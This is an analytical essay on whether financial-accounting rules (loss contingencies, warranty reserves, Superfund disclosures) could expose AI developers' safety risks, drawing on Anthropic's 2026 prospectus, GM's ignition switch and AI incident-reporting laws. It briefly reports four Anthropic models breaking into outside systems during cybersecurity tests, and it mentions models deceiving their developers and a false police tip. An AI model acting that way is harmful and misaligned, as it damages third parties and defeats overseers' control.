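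US companies can also estimate losses across many claims if they have enough experience with similar claims. Some companies that face asbestos claims record what they expect to pay over the next 20 years, including to people who have not sued yet. They can do this because they have years or decades of settlements on which to base the estimate. No AI developer has a comparable history of injury claims.

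In the third case, the expected loss is as large as in the first, but the developer doesn't have to mention it in the note because a 1% chance is well within the usual meaning of remote. Even over ten years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is below 10% (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%).

Besides pointing to the low probability, the developer could argue that a catastrophe that hasn't happened is no more a loss contingency than next year's traffic accidents are. An outsider might answer that the model is already on sale and that the rule covers some hazards in products a company has sold (FASB's examples are drugs and toys). But a company accrues for such a hazard only if it has discovered the hazard and expects claims as a result. The rule clearly doesn't cover a danger that exists only in models the developer hasn't built yet.

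The third risk can still be material. Under the test in *Basic*, which weighs probability against magnitude, it counts as $2 billion a year, or $500 million a quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, which an extra $500 million cost would have nearly doubled. The full $200 billion loss would exceed the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand in October. A reasonable investor would very probably want to know about a risk of that size, even if $2 billion looks small next to the company's value.

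The two tests give different answers because FASB's rule excludes losses that are too unlikely, however large they are. The third case would reach the note only if its yearly chance rose from 1% to more than 10%, which would put the expected loss above $20 billion. The risk factors section is the natural place to disclose the risk.

### Possible losses in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's largest known legal loss is the $1.5 billion it agreed in 2025 to pay authors who had brought a copyright suit over its copying of their books. It had told the court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle because a trial could have cost it as much as $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

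The final cost of a case can be far below the worst possible outcome. The settlement was 0.15% of the $1 trillion that Anthropic feared. If Anthropic had been a listed company at the time, and had thought a loss probable but had no best estimate, it would have accrued only the bottom of its range. A reader could have learned much more about the possible damages from the court file.

The settlement would also have mattered much more to investors in 2025 than it did a year later. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion when its revenue was running at $5 billion a year, so the settlement equaled about 30% of a year's revenue. By October 2026, it equaled about 1% of the money Anthropic had on hand. The figure isn't evidence of how the company's models behave, because the authors were suing over the material it had used to train them.

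Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that, according to the prospectus, insurance did not cover the whole settlement. US companies must estimate a liability separately from any insurance money they hope to recover. When a company publishes both figures, readers can see how much of a loss its insurers have agreed to cover.

Sellers also lists uncapped indemnities among the prospectus's disclosures. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, for example if a third party sues a customer over the customer's use of a model. An uncapped one sets no maximum on what Anthropic might have to pay. Under ASC 450-20, Anthropic would not normally accrue a loss until something happened that made a payment probable, and by then many customers could be affected.

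Anthropic also warned that agents acting on users' behalf could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Almazora (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that people might accuse the company of negligence, selling a defective product or failing to warn them. Anthropic told investors that courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. The answer affects its liability because, in much of the United States, the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while a service provider is usually liable only if it was careless. Until courts decide, a developer can plausibly write that it cannot estimate its losses.

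The prospectus also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand in October 2026. A civil investigative demand is a compulsory request for information, similar to a subpoena. Almazora reports that this one covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

In Deloitte's example of a company under government investigation, managers first assess whether the agency will probably bring a claim, and then whether the company will probably lose it. Anthropic would accrue a loss only if both were probable and it could estimate the amount. Since a demand of this kind is not an accusation, Anthropic could reasonably disclose it at this early stage without giving a figure.

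The demand could still help someone checking a safety claim. The FTC can obtain internal documents that outsiders cannot, and if it sues, it will have to set out specific allegations in a public complaint. They could then compare those allegations with what Anthropic had published. If the FTC finds nothing wrong, the investigation may end without the public seeing any of the documents.

An incident can matter a great deal for safety without appearing in the note. For example, four Anthropic models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The victims might have grounds for a claim, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. But victims who know about an incident have not necessarily shown that they are aware of a possible legal claim, and any damages might be tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic had good reason to describe the break-ins in its risk factors,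 but ASC 450-20 might not have required it to mention them in the accounts.

### The warning about insurance

In its risk factors, Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise.

FASB's rule did not require this warning, since companies may leave uninsured risks out of the note. An accrual would not have replaced the missing insurance, because it lowers a company's reported profit without giving it any more money to pay victims. If a catastrophe cost $200 billion and the developer had $131 billion and no insurance, it would need to find another $69 billion or leave some of the victims unpaid. Shareholders could lose their whole investment, but they would not normally have to cover the shortfall.

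Insurers could be useful to outsiders because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. If several refused to cover a developer's agents, or charged one developer much more than another, that would be some evidence of how they saw the danger. The warning itself is weaker evidence, because insurers may be unable to cover a $200 billion loss from any cause, and they may avoid AI because they have too little data, not because they have found it dangerous. To judge what they think of Anthropic, a reader would need to know how much cover the company has, what it costs and what the policies exclude.

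### Suits over deaths linked to chatbots

Several families have sued chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, over the deaths of relatives who had been talking to their products. These suits bear on safety claims because the families allege that the products were dangerous and that the companies failed to protect vulnerable users. How much a defendant discloses depends largely on its size and whether it is publicly traded.

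OpenAI publishes no accounts. Alphabet does, but it is so large that it could mention a $100 million claim only in a general sentence about personal injury suits, or leave it out. A small listed developer facing the same claim might have to describe it in a separate paragraph and estimate the loss. If a large company's note doesn't mention a death, readers can't tell from that whether the company was at fault.

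If a lawsuit is large enough to appear in the note, the way the defendant reports it should change as the case proceeds. At first, the defendant may consider a loss remote, or call it reasonably possible and say that it cannot estimate the amount. If it offers to settle, it normally has to accrue at least the amount of the offer. If it loses at trial, it has to accrue a loss unless it has strong evidence that it will win on appeal. A reader can therefore compare the wording from one quarter to the next and check the dates of any changes against the court's public record.

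Suppose a developer describes a suit in the same words for a year after a judge has let it go to trial. It may still be unable to estimate the loss. But if it then announces a $300 million settlement without ever having disclosed a possible loss, a reader could fairly ask when it first thought it might have to pay. The court file is likely to be more useful than the accounts for assessing the safety claim itself. It may contain the conversations, the company's internal messages and testimony from the people who designed the safeguards, unless the parties settle first or the judge seals the documents.

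### The proposal to disclose remote but severe losses

FASB once tried to loosen the rule that keeps the third case out of the note. It began that project in 2007, after users of financial statements asked for better information about lawsuits and environmental risks, according to Accounting Today's *FASB cancels loss contingencies disclosure project*.

The first draft, published on 5 June 2008, would have made companies disclose some remote losses if they could have a severe impact within about a year, as Mondaq's *FASB deliberations return to litigation contingency disclosures* explains. It would not have changed the rules on when to accrue a loss. The draft was so controversial that FASB agreed in September to reconsider it, according to Gibson Dunn (2008).

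FASB's second draft, in July 2010, would still have required companies to disclose even remote losses that could severely disrupt their finances "due to their nature, potential magnitude or potential timing", according to Mondaq's *FASB proposes changes to loss contingencies disclosure requirements*. Cooley's *FASB Meeting on Statement No. 5, Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* summarises the board's reasoning that investors might need this information to understand how vulnerable a company was.

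Companies and their lawyers objected mainly that the disclosures would hurt them in court. FASB had proposed, among other things, that companies sometimes disclose how much a plaintiff was claiming. FASB's staff reported "overwhelming opposition" to both drafts, according to Reed Smith (2012). On 9 July 2012 the board voted 5–2 to drop the project (Cahill, *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda*, 2012).

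One of the board's reasons was that companies had begun to follow the existing rule better because the SEC was scrutinising their disclosures, according to Deloitte's *Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2012). This was a fair answer to investors who complained about vague notes on ordinary lawsuits, but it did not help with remote losses, which a company can leave out and still follow the rule perfectly.

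The objection about lawsuits is strong when someone is already suing the company and could use the information. If a developer being sued announced that it saw a 5% chance of losing $50 billion, the plaintiffs would certainly quote the figure. The objection is weaker for a catastrophe that has not happened, because nobody is suing over it yet. Even then, the developer's lawyers would worry that a future victim could use the estimate to show that the company had known about the danger.

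The 2010 draft would have done little about such catastrophes anyway. FASB planned to keep the existing rule on claims that nobody had yet made, and it did not propose to treat future accidents as loss contingencies. If thieves stole a model and used it to cause enormous damage, the developer might have had to disclose even a 5% chance of a ruinous loss once the victims sued. Before the theft, it could still have left the danger out of its accounts.

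## Product warranties and whether AI failures could be reserved for

Companies cannot accrue for future accidents, but a carmaker does record a liability, called a warranty reserve, for the cost of next year's repairs to the cars it has just sold. It does so because it has already promised those repairs and some of the cars will almost certainly need them.

ASC 460, the US rule on guarantees, requires a company to record the estimated cost of warranty claims at the time of sale, provided that claims are probable and it can make a reasonable estimate. Warranty Week's *Warranty Accounting Standards* (2013) reproduces the main paragraphs. Without this rule, a company that sold a million badly made dishwashers in December could report the revenue that year and most of the repair costs later. The company doesn't need to know which customers will claim. If one dishwasher in 50 breaks down, a company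 that sells a million can expect about 20,000 repairs.

A company with no claims history may use the experience of others in the same business. If it still cannot make a reasonable estimate, it records no reserve. It may then have to consider whether to delay counting the sale as revenue until the warranty expires or it has more experience.

### The yearly table

Since the end of 2002, US companies have also had to publish a table showing how the reserve changed during the period and explain how they estimate it. FASB introduced the table after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, in a rule that mostly concerned guarantees of loans and leases.

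Of the table's five required lines, the change to old estimates is the most useful to an outsider because it shows how far off the company's estimates were for products it had already sold. A positive number means those products are costing more than the company expected.

Suppose a company sells a million dishwashers a year and advertises every new model as its most reliable yet. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

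| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening balance | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| New warranties | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Changes to old estimates | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Payments | (50) | (58) | (72) |
| Closing balance | 100 | 102 | 115 |

At the start of Year 3, the company expected to spend $102 million repairing machines it had already sold. By the end of the year, it had raised that estimate by $35 million, or about a third. Repair payments had also risen by 44% in two years, although sales had not grown. If the machines were becoming more reliable, revisions to the estimate should have been close to zero or negative.

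The company still reserves $50 for each new machine, as it did before the trouble started. Either it has fixed the fault in the latest model or it will have to correct the reserve again next year.

The table doesn't prove that the advertisements are false. Repairs may have become more expensive because of wages or parts, or the company may have started repairing out-of-warranty machines to keep customers happy. But a reader can now ask the company a specific question based on figures it had to publish.

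### Ford's figures for 2025

Ford's table appears in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to the company's 2025 accounts. Its figures cover ordinary warranties and recalls, minus what Ford expects to recover from suppliers.

| $ millions | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening balance | 11,504 | 14,032 |
| New warranties | 6,294 | 6,707 |
| Changes to old estimates | 2,690 | 2,266 |
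| Payments | (5,831) | (5,733) |
| Currency and other | (625) | (82) |
| Closing balance | 14,032 | 17,190 |

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that in 2025 the company had been "lowering material and warranty costs and making real progress on quality", according to DBusiness' *Ford Reports Net Loss of $8.2B on Record Revenue of $187.3B*. The table only weakly supports this. Payments fell by less than 2%, and new warranties and corrections together cost Ford $8.97 billion, down from $8.98 billion the year before. The reserve grew by almost half in two years, and Ford said recalls and similar programmes could cost up to $1.7 billion more than it had recorded.

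Farley could still be right about quality, because the corrections concern vehicles that Ford sold in earlier years. Ford also estimates the cost of new warranties from past claims, so an improvement in its latest vehicles would take time to appear in the table. If the improvement is real, the corrections should shrink over the next few years.

### Whether the reserves contain information

A large reserve can be a sign of reliable products. In a theory that goes back to the economist Michael Spence, a company that makes reliable products can afford a generous warranty, while a company that makes bad ones would lose money by copying it. In other economists' models, less reliable products carry the more generous warranties, for example because customers take less care of a product with a good warranty.

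The new tables let accounting researchers test this. In *Warranty Reserve* (2011), Cohen, Darrough and colleagues concluded that reserves contain information about companies' future performance and that managers also use them to meet earnings targets. The 2008 draft by Cohen and colleagues describes a sample of 600 manufacturers with 4,521 quarterly observations from 2003 to 2006.

In that draft, unusually high warranty expenses tended to be followed by faster sales growth in the next few quarters, while unusually high claims went with slower growth. Someone looking for quality problems should therefore focus more on payments and corrections than on the size of the reserve.

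Investors seemed to understand that a warranty reserve is a debt as well as a signal. With analysts' growth forecasts held constant, each extra dollar of warranty liability was associated with a share value about a dollar lower.

To look for manipulation, the researchers examined companies that had narrowly avoided a loss or a fall in earnings. These companies recorded lower warranty expenses than others in their industries. The researchers found no such pattern among companies that had narrowly met analysts' forecasts, and none at all when they compared each company with its own figures from a year earlier. The evidence for manipulation is therefore suggestive but depends on the comparison used. Managers did have room to manipulate earnings, since the typical company's warranty expense equalled about 13% of its net profit or loss.

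Publishing the corrections may discourage manipulation. *The Effects of Ex Post Disclosures of Prior-Period Estimation Errors* (Lee, 2011) studied 177 companies and found that investors reacted less to surprising earnings from companies whose past corrections had been erratic. Signs of manipulation also weakened after the table became compulsory, but this second finding comes from only 30 companies, which may not be typical because they had chosen to publish some older figures.

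### The General Motors ignition switch

The best-known failure of this system concerns the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, which cut the power steering and brakes and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. The lawyer who ran GM's compensation fund attributed 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the defect, according to Accounting Today's *GM to pay $1 million to settle accounting charges*.

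GM's warranty table gave investors no warning. *GM 2014 10K* shows that corrections to old estimates fell from $504 million in 2012 to $49 million in 2013. The reserve barely changed, ending 2013 at $7.6 billion. Anyone who used those corrections to judge GM's older cars that winter would have concluded that they were turning out much as the company had expected.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of General Motors Company* (2017), a GM engineer told his supervisor in April 2012 that the switch was probably why airbags had failed to inflate. The supervisor told a senior manager and a company lawyer the same day. Nobody told the accountants responsible for the warranty reserve until November 2013. A month later they recorded $41 million, less than 1% of the reserve, for a recall of three models.

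GM announced the first recall in February 2014. It eventually covered 2.6 million vehicles and cost about $680 million, including repairs to the ignition locks and transport for owners.

The accounting method helps explain why the table missed the problem. GM estimated the cost of small recalls, up to $5 million each, when it sold the cars. It recorded the cost of a larger recall only once the recall was probable, which in practice meant after its engineers had formally referred the problem to the committees that decided on recalls. The table therefore left out dangerous design faults that needed large recalls until GM was close to announcing them.

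In the second quarter of 2014, GM began to reserve for all North American recalls at the time of sale. It added $874 million to its reserves for cars it had already sold, in a quarter when its pre-tax profit was $33 million. This adjustment made up about three-quarters of the year's corrections, so the large number in the 2014 table mostly reflected a change in accounting method, which GM made after the public knew about the defective ignition switches.

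The new method seems to have worked reasonably well. GM announced another 23 recalls in the second half of the year, covering about 8.1 million vehicles, and had to add only about $200 million to the estimate. But according to General Motors' *GM 2014 Q2* (2014), claims data outside North America were too sparse for the new method, so recalls there stayed on the old one.

The table also left out the initial $400 million that GM recorded to compensate victims and their families. GM recorded it as a separate liability because a warranty reserve covers the cost of repairing a car, not of compensating people the car harms.

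The SEC fined GM $1 million because nobody had told its accountants about a possible recall, so they couldn't judge whether to disclose it. The SEC did not accuse GM of recording the wrong amount, and GM neither admitted nor denied the findings. The judge in the SolarWinds case refused to treat weak computer security as a failure of accounting controls, but the GM order rests on the narrower point that information didn't reach the accountants. An AI developer whose safety staff kept a costly incident from its accountants could face the same charge, although no court has tested that charge because GM settled.

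### Whether AI services meet the same conditions

Warranty tables are useful for ordinary faults because manufacturers sell many similar units, customers often file claims, contracts require the company to pay, and auditors check the yearly totals. AI services meet some of these conditions better than others.

They easily meet the first on volume, since a popular model handles far more requests in a day than Ford sells cars in a year. But a carmaker can watch one model year for a decade, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. Claims on the old model are then a poor guide to claims on the new one. All copies of a model also share its flaws, so a newly discovered weakness can affect every customer at once, as GM's switch did.

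AI models often make mistakes, but few turn into claims. The owner of a car that won't start takes it to a dealer, who sends the manufacturer a bill. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may not notice, and if they do, they usually ask again or give up, so the developer has no invoices from which to build a claims history. If the developer retrains the model to correct the fault, it will probably record the cost as research and development.

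Developers' contracts are the biggest obstacle to reserving for AI failures. Ford promises to "repair, replace, or adjust" defective parts, according to a passage of its annual report reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. AI developers, by contrast, typically offer their services "as is" and disclaim any warranty that the output will be accurate or suitable, so they have no duty to pay for a bad answer and nothing to reserve for.

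Even a developer that promised good answers might not have to publish a warranty table. Most customers use AI as a service on the developer's computers, and ASC 460 excludes a service provider's promise about the quality of its own services because that promise concerns the provider's future performance. A promise to fix work already delivered might count as a warranty, depending on its exact terms, since the revenue rules quoted in Deloitte's *Warranties* allow for warranties on services as well as goods.

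The warranty rules apply more easily to AI inside a physical product. Ford says software updates are increasingly part of its warranty repairs and recalls, so a fault in a car's driving software could show up in Ford's warranty table. If another company had supplied the software, the table would not show whose model had failed.

The fourth condition is the easiest for a listed developer to meet. Its auditors already check its yearly accounts and could check a total for AI failures too, if the company kept one. GM also had auditors, but its table still gave no information about the switch because the engineers' knowledge never reached the accounts.

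### What an AI failure reserve might contain

Developers do pay for some failures. Business customers may receive service credits, which are discounts on later bills, if a service is unavailable for longer than their contract allows. Some customers get refunds. Developers may also have to pay under indemnities such as Anthropic's, and they spend money investigating and containing incidents.

These costs now appear in different parts of the accounts. Credits and refunds generally reduce revenue. The rule on loss contingencies covers both promises to pay for copyright and patent claims against customers and compensation a company legally owes for harm its products cause, so neither would appear in a warranty table. Incident response costs are mostly salaries and outside specialists, and developers normally record them as they spend the money.

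A developer could still put them in one table, which might be called an AI failure reserve. The figures here are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | Service credits | Refunds | Indemnities | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening balance | 20 | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| Expected cost of new sales | 90 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Changes to old estimates | 0 | (5) | 10 | 45 |
| Payments | (85) | (65) | (30) | (60) |
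| Closing balance | 25 | 15 | 80 | 25 |

The developer expected to spend $10 million on incidents connected with earlier sales, then raised that estimate by $45 million. If it had told customers that year that its agents were becoming more dependable, they would have good reason to ask why the estimate rose. Current accounting rules would not let it record most future incident-response costs as a liability, because it does not yet owe them to anyone, so it would have to publish that column as extra information outside the balance sheet.

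The columns differ in how much they reveal about safety. Service credits measure interruptions, so customers receive none when a model gives dangerous advice but stays available. Refunds cover billing errors and changes of mind as well as faulty answers. Indemnity payments may mostly concern copyright. Incident response costs are the most closely related to safety but also the easiest to understate, because a developer can decide how much of its engineers' time to count.

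*How Firm Innovativeness and Unexpected Product Reliability Failures Affect Profitability*, a study of warranty claims, found that manufacturers' standard warranty accounting may substantially understate the cost of product failures. Much of that cost seems to fall on overheads, equipment and inventory.

A dollar total would also hide incidents that were alarming but cost little, which may be true of the break-ins by Anthropic's models. A developer could partly solve this by publishing the number and type of incidents alongside the amounts.

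For common failures, such a table could work well. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100 million tasks a year and make a costly mistake in one of every 10,000. The developer should expect 10,000 mistakes a year. If the mistakes are independent, chance alone would seldom move that total by more than about 200, or 2%. If the error rate doubled, the change would be obvious within weeks. An outsider who saw the yearly payments could compare them with the developer's claims about reliability.

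The risk of a rare catastrophe leaves no such record. If the yearly chance is 1%, the table will show nothing in 99 years out of 100, just as it would if the chance were zero. Even if the yearly chance were 5%, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of ten years without a catastrophe. An observer relying only on the record would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%, and the models and their safeguards would have to stay the same throughout.

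Other companies' experience would not help an AI developer much in estimating the cost of a catastrophe, because no AI developer has a record of catastrophes. GM began to reserve for large recalls at the time of sale only after it had recalled about 29 million vehicles in six months, which gave it enough data to estimate their cost.

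## Environmental liabilities and the value of an outside register

GM's warranty table did not reveal the ignition switch defect because it depended on what the company's engineers told its accountants. Disclosures about polluted land are easier to check because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps its own list of the companies that may have to pay for cleaning up a site. A reader can therefore compare an annual report with a record the company did not write. Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1990s, but their results are less clear than the figures campaigners quote from them.

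### How polluters came to report clean-up costs

In 1980 Congress passed the law known as Superfund to deal with abandoned hazardous waste. The owners and operators of a site may have to pay, as may the companies that produced the waste and the transporters that chose where to take it. EPA's *Superfund Liability* describes this liability as retroactive, so it covers dumping from before 1980, and strict, so a company cannot escape it by showing that it was careful. It is also "joint and several", so any one company can owe the whole bill if nobody can separate its share of the harm from the others'. The Congressional Research Service notes that the courts arrived at these features by interpreting the law.

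A company that had sent a few truckloads of solvent to a landfill in 1965 could find twenty years later that it owed millions of dollars. Because the dumping had already happened, the possible cost was a loss contingency. But managers could say they were unable to estimate it because they did not know how far the contamination had spread, how clean the regulator would want the land to be, or how much other polluters and insurers would pay. Companies handled these uncertainties differently, and the SEC staff later recalled that in some cases "the full magnitude of contingent environmental liabilities was not clearly depicted".

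The SEC staff responded in 1993 with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 92. They told companies not to wait for a single exact figure before recording a liability, and gave examples of what they expected companies to disclose about contaminated sites. Many companies were slow to comply. In a Price Waterhouse survey from about that time, roughly 62% of the public companies that replied admitted leaving known environmental problems out of their financial reports.

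The accounting profession added its own guidance in 1996, now part of a rule called ASC 410-30. According to Deloitte's *Accounting for Environmental Obligations*, the guidance applies the ordinary test for loss contingencies to the circumstances of US environmental law. Most usefully for an outsider, the guidance treats a letter from EPA naming a company a "potentially responsible party" at a site as a sign that a liability is probable. It also lists the costs to include in the estimate of the liability, such as litigation, clean-up and later monitoring.

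A company that finds contamination on its own land has more freedom. According to Deloitte's *Disclosure Considerations*, it need not disclose anything if it concludes that it has no current legal duty to clean up. But if the law requires it to report a spill and begin a study, the disclosure rules apply even if no regulator is involved.

### A fixed sum instead of a judgement

Item 103 of the SEC's Regulation S-K also requires companies to describe their legal proceedings. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, a company must disclose a proceeding under environmental law if it is material or if the amount at stake exceeds 10% of the company's current assets. The company must also disclose any such proceeding in which a government is a party and could impose a monetary sanction, unless it reasonably believes that the sanction will be below $300,000.

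The SEC set this last sum at $100,000 in 1982 and raised it in 2020, as Spencer Fane's *EPA Penalties May No Longer Require Disclosure as SEC Amends SK-103* explains. A company can now also choose a higher threshold, up to the lower of $1 million or 1% of its current assets, but it must disclose its choice.

A fine of $350,000 would equal about one-millionth of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. No reasonable investor would call that material, but Alphabet would have to disclose the case unless it had chosen a higher threshold. A fixed threshold helps outsiders because it applies regardless of the company's size. *Environmental Disclosure* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, points out that under a materiality test, a company that reports nothing may have no liabilities, may have judged them immaterial, or may be breaking the rules.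 With a fixed threshold, a reader who finds a $500,000 case missing from a filing can rule out the first two explanations, though the company could still say that it had reasonably expected a smaller penalty.

However, the fixed disclosure threshold does not apply to the largest costs. PwC's *Section 105 Item 103 Legal Proceedings* reproduces an answer from SEC staff that clean-up costs agreed with EPA in the normal course of Superfund negotiations are generally not "sanctions". A company large enough to treat $50 million as immaterial may therefore have to disclose a $350,000 fine for a late permit but not a $50 million clean-up.

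Critics also told GAO that companies could consider each site separately. Forty clean-ups at $5 million each might all seem too small to disclose, even though they would cost $200 million together. Companies replied that a combined figure could also mislead investors, by making a minor contributor to many sites look like the sole polluter of a few large ones. They thought the fixed sum was outdated and wanted the SEC to raise it to $1 million.

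### Checking a filing against EPA's list

At a contaminated site, EPA searches for everyone who may be responsible, sends them notice letters and publishes a list of the recipients. An older version of this list, described in EPA's *Site Enforcement Tracking System (SETS)*, recorded each recipient's name and address, the date of the notice, and the name and number of the site. EPA's *Superfund Data and Reports* adds lists of settlements and of the claims the agency has placed on polluters' property.

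Suppose the list gives 30 names for an old landfill. Many will be subsidiaries, or companies that have since been sold or renamed, so the reader has to find out which listed company owns each one today. Companies attach a list of their significant subsidiaries to Form 10-K, which helps with this. The reader then searches each owner's annual reports, from the year of the letter onwards, for the site's name and for terms such as "Superfund" and "potentially responsible party".

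Searching the whole report is important. GAO looked for statements about possible limits on greenhouse gases in the 2003 filings of 20 electricity companies and found them in 19. Seven companies put them only in the description of the business, two only in the financial data, two only in management's discussion of the results, and eight in several places.

The date of the notice letter can be as useful as the name, because the company must have known about the problem by then. Readers who suspect that a risk described as hypothetical has already occurred usually struggle to find such a date. EPA has also sent companies facing enforcement a notice that SEC registrants "have a duty to disclose" such proceedings, so those companies cannot claim ignorance of the rules.

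A company on the list does not necessarily owe anything. It may have sent a kind of waste that doesn't create liability, settled for a few thousand dollars, or received the letter by mistake. A reader who finds nothing in the annual report can then ask the company how much it expects to pay.

Under a 1990 agreement, EPA sent the SEC enforcement data every quarter, but the data described individual facilities, and even SEC staff could not readily tell which parent company was responsible for reporting them. The regular transfers stopped. By June 2005, after GAO had recommended closer cooperation, the SEC had gained access to a non-public EPA system that tracks enforcement cases, according to GAO.

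The EPA also reads companies' filings. Li and Wang (2024), in *On the EPA's Radar*, tracked the agency's downloads from the SEC's website and found that it was more likely to consult financial reports during enforcement investigations than during routine monitoring. The agency seems to use these reports to judge whether a polluter can pay.

### What the comparisons found

The most quoted result comes from a study that EPA completed in 1998. According to the Rose Foundation's *Request for Rulemaking for Clarification of Material Disclosures* (2002), a petition from an environmental charity, 74% of companies had failed to report cases that could lead to sanctions above $100,000. Companies had correctly disclosed 26% of the proceedings involving penalties, 16% of those in which a court had ordered an environmental project, and only 4% of those requiring them to correct pollution under the hazardous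 waste law. The 74% and the 26% add up to 100%, so the 74% may describe proceedings rather than companies.

EPA never published the study. GAO learned that the agency had held back two such studies because it doubted their methods. When EPA officials checked one, they found many cases in which companies had disclosed information the contractor had counted as missing. Some had disclosed it before the period the contractor searched. In other cases, the contractor had used poor search terms or the wrong criteria for a correct disclosure. GAO did not date the two studies, but one is very likely the 1998 study, which ISHN's *Toxic problems?* (2004) also describes as unpublished.

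Andrea Romi, then a doctoral student, later made a similar comparison using EPA sanctions from 1996 to 2006, excluding Superfund cases. She found that 72% of the companies had not disclosed sanctions of $100,000 or more, according to the University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions*. This is further evidence that many companies ignored a rule that left them little room for judgement, though it does not confirm the 1998 figure.

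Romi also found that the shares of companies that disclosed their sanctions tended to fall, which gave companies a reason to stay silent. Her test covered only 17 companies, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but honest companies may have taken a loss that the others avoided. The SEC did little to counter this incentive. GAO could find only four enforcement actions over inadequate environmental disclosure between 1977 and 2004. None had come from the SEC staff who review filings. Those staff looked at between 8% and 20% of annual reports each year.

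Superfund researchers have had more trouble measuring compliance because they must judge materiality as well as match names. GAO began with 27 studies from 1995 to 2003 and dropped 12, eight of them because their methods were very weak or poorly explained. Nine of the remaining 15 assessed whether companies had disclosed enough, and most concluded that they had not. But all nine used standards that went beyond the SEC's requirements or rested on the researchers' own reading of them. GAO concluded that nobody could tell how well companies were complying without seeing their internal records.

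In *The GAO investigation of corporate environmental disclosure*, Patten and Freedman (2008) called GAO's report "an opportunity missed". Both had answered GAO's survey of experts, and Freedman had co-written five of the 15 studies, so they were not neutral judges. GAO's objection is still strong, because a researcher can prove that a name on EPA's list is missing from a 10-K but usually cannot prove that the missing amount was material.

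In one of the studies that GAO kept, Mary Barth, Maureen McNichols and Peter Wilson (1997) investigated why companies disclose environmental liabilities. They compared the amount of disclosure in 257 companies' reports for 1989 to 1993 with information from EPA and other public sources. The companies came from four industries with many Superfund sites. Disclosure varied with regulation and enforcement, companies' concerns about lawsuits and negotiations, and their relations with investors. It also varied with uncertainty about how the polluters would divide the cleanup costs, but not with uncertainty about the site itself.

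The last two findings cast some doubt on the usual excuse that companies stayed silent because they did not know how contaminated the land was. If that were the main reason, uncertainty about the site should have mattered. A company still arguing with 29 others about its share has a different reason to keep its estimate private. GAO's main reservation about the study was that it did not explain how EPA's names were matched to companies or how accurate the matches were.

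The evidence on whether new guidance helped is mixed. A study of 199 large companies found that more of them reported environmental liabilities after Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 92. *Changing superfund disclosure* (2000) found that 95 companies' annual reports for 1994 contained more about Superfund and the environment in general than their reports for 1986. But *Some New Evidence on the Effectiveness of Authoritative Environmental Reporting Guidance* (Freedman and Stagliano, 2007) found no overall improvement in the two years after the 1996 accounting guidance took effect among 126 companies that were each on EPA's list for more than one site. By then the companies most willing to disclose may already have been doing so, or the SEC's attention may have had more effect than further accounting guidance.

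### The nearest records for AI

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a public authority. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

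| | What developers report | To whom | How fast | Can the public see the developer's name? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone is killed or injured; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No; the office will publish anonymous yearly totals from 2027 |
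| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same events | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | There is no public list of incidents by developer |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious security breaches | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No; the reports are confidential |

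None of these records works like EPA's list, because an outsider cannot look up a developer in any of them. California exempts the reports from its public records law. The yearly totals will still be somewhat useful. If California reports that nobody was hurt after the theft of a model, that supports every developer's claim to have avoided such an incident, provided they all reported honestly. If it reports one case, readers will know that some developer had such an incident but not which one, and they will have to ask all of them.

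SB 53's definitions are also narrow. The law would not require a report if thieves copied a model without hurting anyone, whereas the EU code treats model theft as a serious security breach and gives the developer five days to report it. The break-ins by four of Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests would probably not count in California either, because nobody died or was injured and the rule on deceptive models covers only those that deceive their own developer in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall outside the law for similar reasons. Readers of Anthropic's November prospectus learned more about the break-ins than they are likely to learn from California's totals.

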